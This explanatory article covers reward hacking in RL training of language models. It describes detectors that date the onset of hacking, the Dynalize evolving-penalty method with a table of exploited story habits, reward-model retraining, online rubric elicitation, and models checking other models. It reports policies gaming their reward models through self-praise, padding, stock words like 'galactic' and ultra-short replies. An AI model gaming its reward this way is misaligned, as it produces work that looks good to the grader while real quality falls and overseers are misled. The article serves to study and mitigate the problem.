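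Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The exception was the rigid format, which the policy could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

The damage could easily have gone unnoticed on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise while training on instructions scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The damage was visible on HealthBench, where the policy trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without the bonus.

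Identifying when the hacking began is also easier than identifying what was being exploited. In the medical run with a planted bias toward particular words, the best detector found the phrase "feel free" but labelled the problem as excessive length. In the run with a bias toward polite phrases, it reported padding with comments about the response. A designer who acted on either label might have shortened the responses and left the planted bias in place.

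The experiment has other limits. Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on runs in which hacking had occurred, so the results don't show how often the detectors raise false alarms. The detectors also read complete logs after training, including the steps where the hacking was obvious, whereas a designer who wants to stop a run has to recognise hacking from its first signs. Finally, all four shortcuts leave visible traces that a program can often count, and a policy that learned to write safe, conventional plots would be much harder to catch.

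### Adding penalties as the hacks appear

If a model can spot a hack during training, it can also write a criterion against it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a method called Dynalize, from the company Sword Health, that keeps a reward model as the main reward and adds penalties as training goes on:

1. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent outputs. It sees their scores and whether each one beat its group's average.
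2. It looks for faults that the reward model seems to favour and proposes a penalty, which must have evidence from at least two prompts.
3. Another check rejects the penalty if an existing one already covers the fault.
4. A smaller judge checks every new output against the active penalties and subtracts 0.5 for each that applies.
5. The program drops a penalty when no output in a step triggers it.

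In the creative-writing run, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against a reward model that had learned from votes on Reddit stories. GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties. These are some of them:

| Step | What the penalty covers |
|---|---|
| 15 | Garbled text, such as stray characters in the middle of a sentence |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, such as a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of continents |
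| 50 | Sentimental epilogues that continue after the story has ended |
| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain |
| 95 | A villain or sceptic converted by one short speech |
| 135 | A final twist in which a harmful act turns out to have saved lives |
| 175 | Invented logs or classified documents inserted into the story |

The program removed one penalty for excessive length but had to restore it at step 45, so a fault can return once the policy is no longer penalized for it.

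Without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of reasoning traces that named it rose from 1% to 59%.

The researchers measured story quality with a separate writing benchmark scored out of 100:

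| Training | Best score | Final score | Loss from best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

Designers could get part of this gain without penalties by stopping the first run when its score peaks. But even the final score with penalties was 1.6 points above that peak. The pattern was similar in counselling, where the final score on a scale from 1 to 6 was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without.

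A penalty also has to be large enough to change the ranking. In the invented example where self-praise earns five extra points, the judge scores Drafts A, B and C at 5, 8 and 9. Subtracting 0.5 from C leaves it first, at 8.5. The penalty has to exceed one point for B to win and four points for C to rank below A. Dynalize subtracts the same amount for every fault, although a reward model may favour some faults much more than others.

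Some of the penalties also apply to techniques that good writers use. A refrain can hold a story together, and some novels consist entirely of invented documents. The researchers acknowledge that a habit may be harmless in one response and a problem only when most responses share it. But the judge applies each penalty to one draft at a time, so it can't allow occasional refrains while discouraging their overuse across responses.

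### Retraining the reward model instead

Penalties don't change the faulty reward model, so it may seem better to fix the model. The Sword Health researchers tried this for counselling. They built about 15,000 new pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies were to the same conversation, but one scored well and triggered no penalties, while the other triggered at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and the original 30,000 examples.

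The policy trained with the new reward model also improved at first and then declined, while its reward kept rising. Most of its faults were new. The old reward model had favoured long replies with several questions, but the new policy's faults included replies as short as "Night.", perhaps because the preferred replies in the new pairs tended to be brief. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on the test set, 78.5% and 78.6%, so test accuracy did not reveal the change.

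This was only one round of retraining, and further rounds might have left fewer faults to find. But each round requires a new reward model and, in this experiment, a new training run, while a new penalty takes effect within a few steps.

### Updating the rubric during training

A designer who already uses a rubric can add criteria in much the same way. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a human-written rubric for each prompt. At each step, a model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria, usually about eight per prompt. One such criterion is that a response should avoid listing too much.

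They justify this with a bound on the error in each update. If $g$ is the direction in which training with the true reward would move the policy, and $\hat g$ is the direction in which the rubric moves it, then

$$\|g - \hat g\| \le C \sum_{\text{missing}} |w_j|$$

where $w_j$ are the weights of the criteria missing from the rubric and $C$ depends on the policy. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit on the error. But the proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria and that the judge marks each one correctly. Both assumptions are doubtful for a story.

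The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general requests. It won 46.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval when trained with the human rubrics alone, and 55.0% with criteria from comparisons against the previous step's policy. Correcting for length shrank the difference from 8.6 points to 2.4, so longer responses may explain much of the gain. New criteria also worked better when the model compared two responses than when it read one.

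The two methods suit different faults. Dynalize's penalties apply to every prompt for as long as the policy keeps triggering them, so they can discourage a habit such as using the word "galactic". Rezaei and colleagues' criteria are specific to one prompt and can reward a good point that the original rubric missed. For the lighthouse story, only Rezaei and colleagues' method would be likely to produce a criterion about the keeper.

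### Who checks the checker?

In all these systems, models look for other models' mistakes. GLM 5.2 both wrote Dynalize's penalties and scored the stories on the writing benchmark, so it may have rewarded stories for lacking the faults it tends to penalize. Two other models confirmed the improvement in counselling, but no other model or human reader evaluated the stories.

Models can also fail together, as the judges from three families did on school mathematics. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses a model to choose between rubrics and acknowledges that the model may misjudge responses whose quality it can't verify. The problem may grow as policies improve. Chen and colleagues used open-weight models as judges while developing Thomson, but report that their own models eventually outperformed these judges and might replace them. The system would then be close to judging itself.

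A checker can be useful without being more capable than the judge, because it can look at different evidence. A model that reads 32 stories together can notice that nearly all of them contain "galactic", even if its literary taste is no better than that of a judge reading them one by one. Reading the examples together doesn't help when the fault is convincing in every one. A checker that accepts an invented usage policy as real might read 32 refusals and conclude that the model being trained had become more careful.

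People can be fooled as well, but they don't need to read much to find a common fault. If a share $p$ of outputs has the fault, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A random sample of 20 stories has an 88% chance of including at least one with a fault that affects one story in ten, and an 18% chance if the fault affects one in a hundred. Reading 20 stories at each of ten points in training would take a person a day or two. They should compare stories from steps throughout training, because Wang and colleagues found that a detector using only the first and last steps detected the hacking but dated it to the end of the run, more than 500 steps late.
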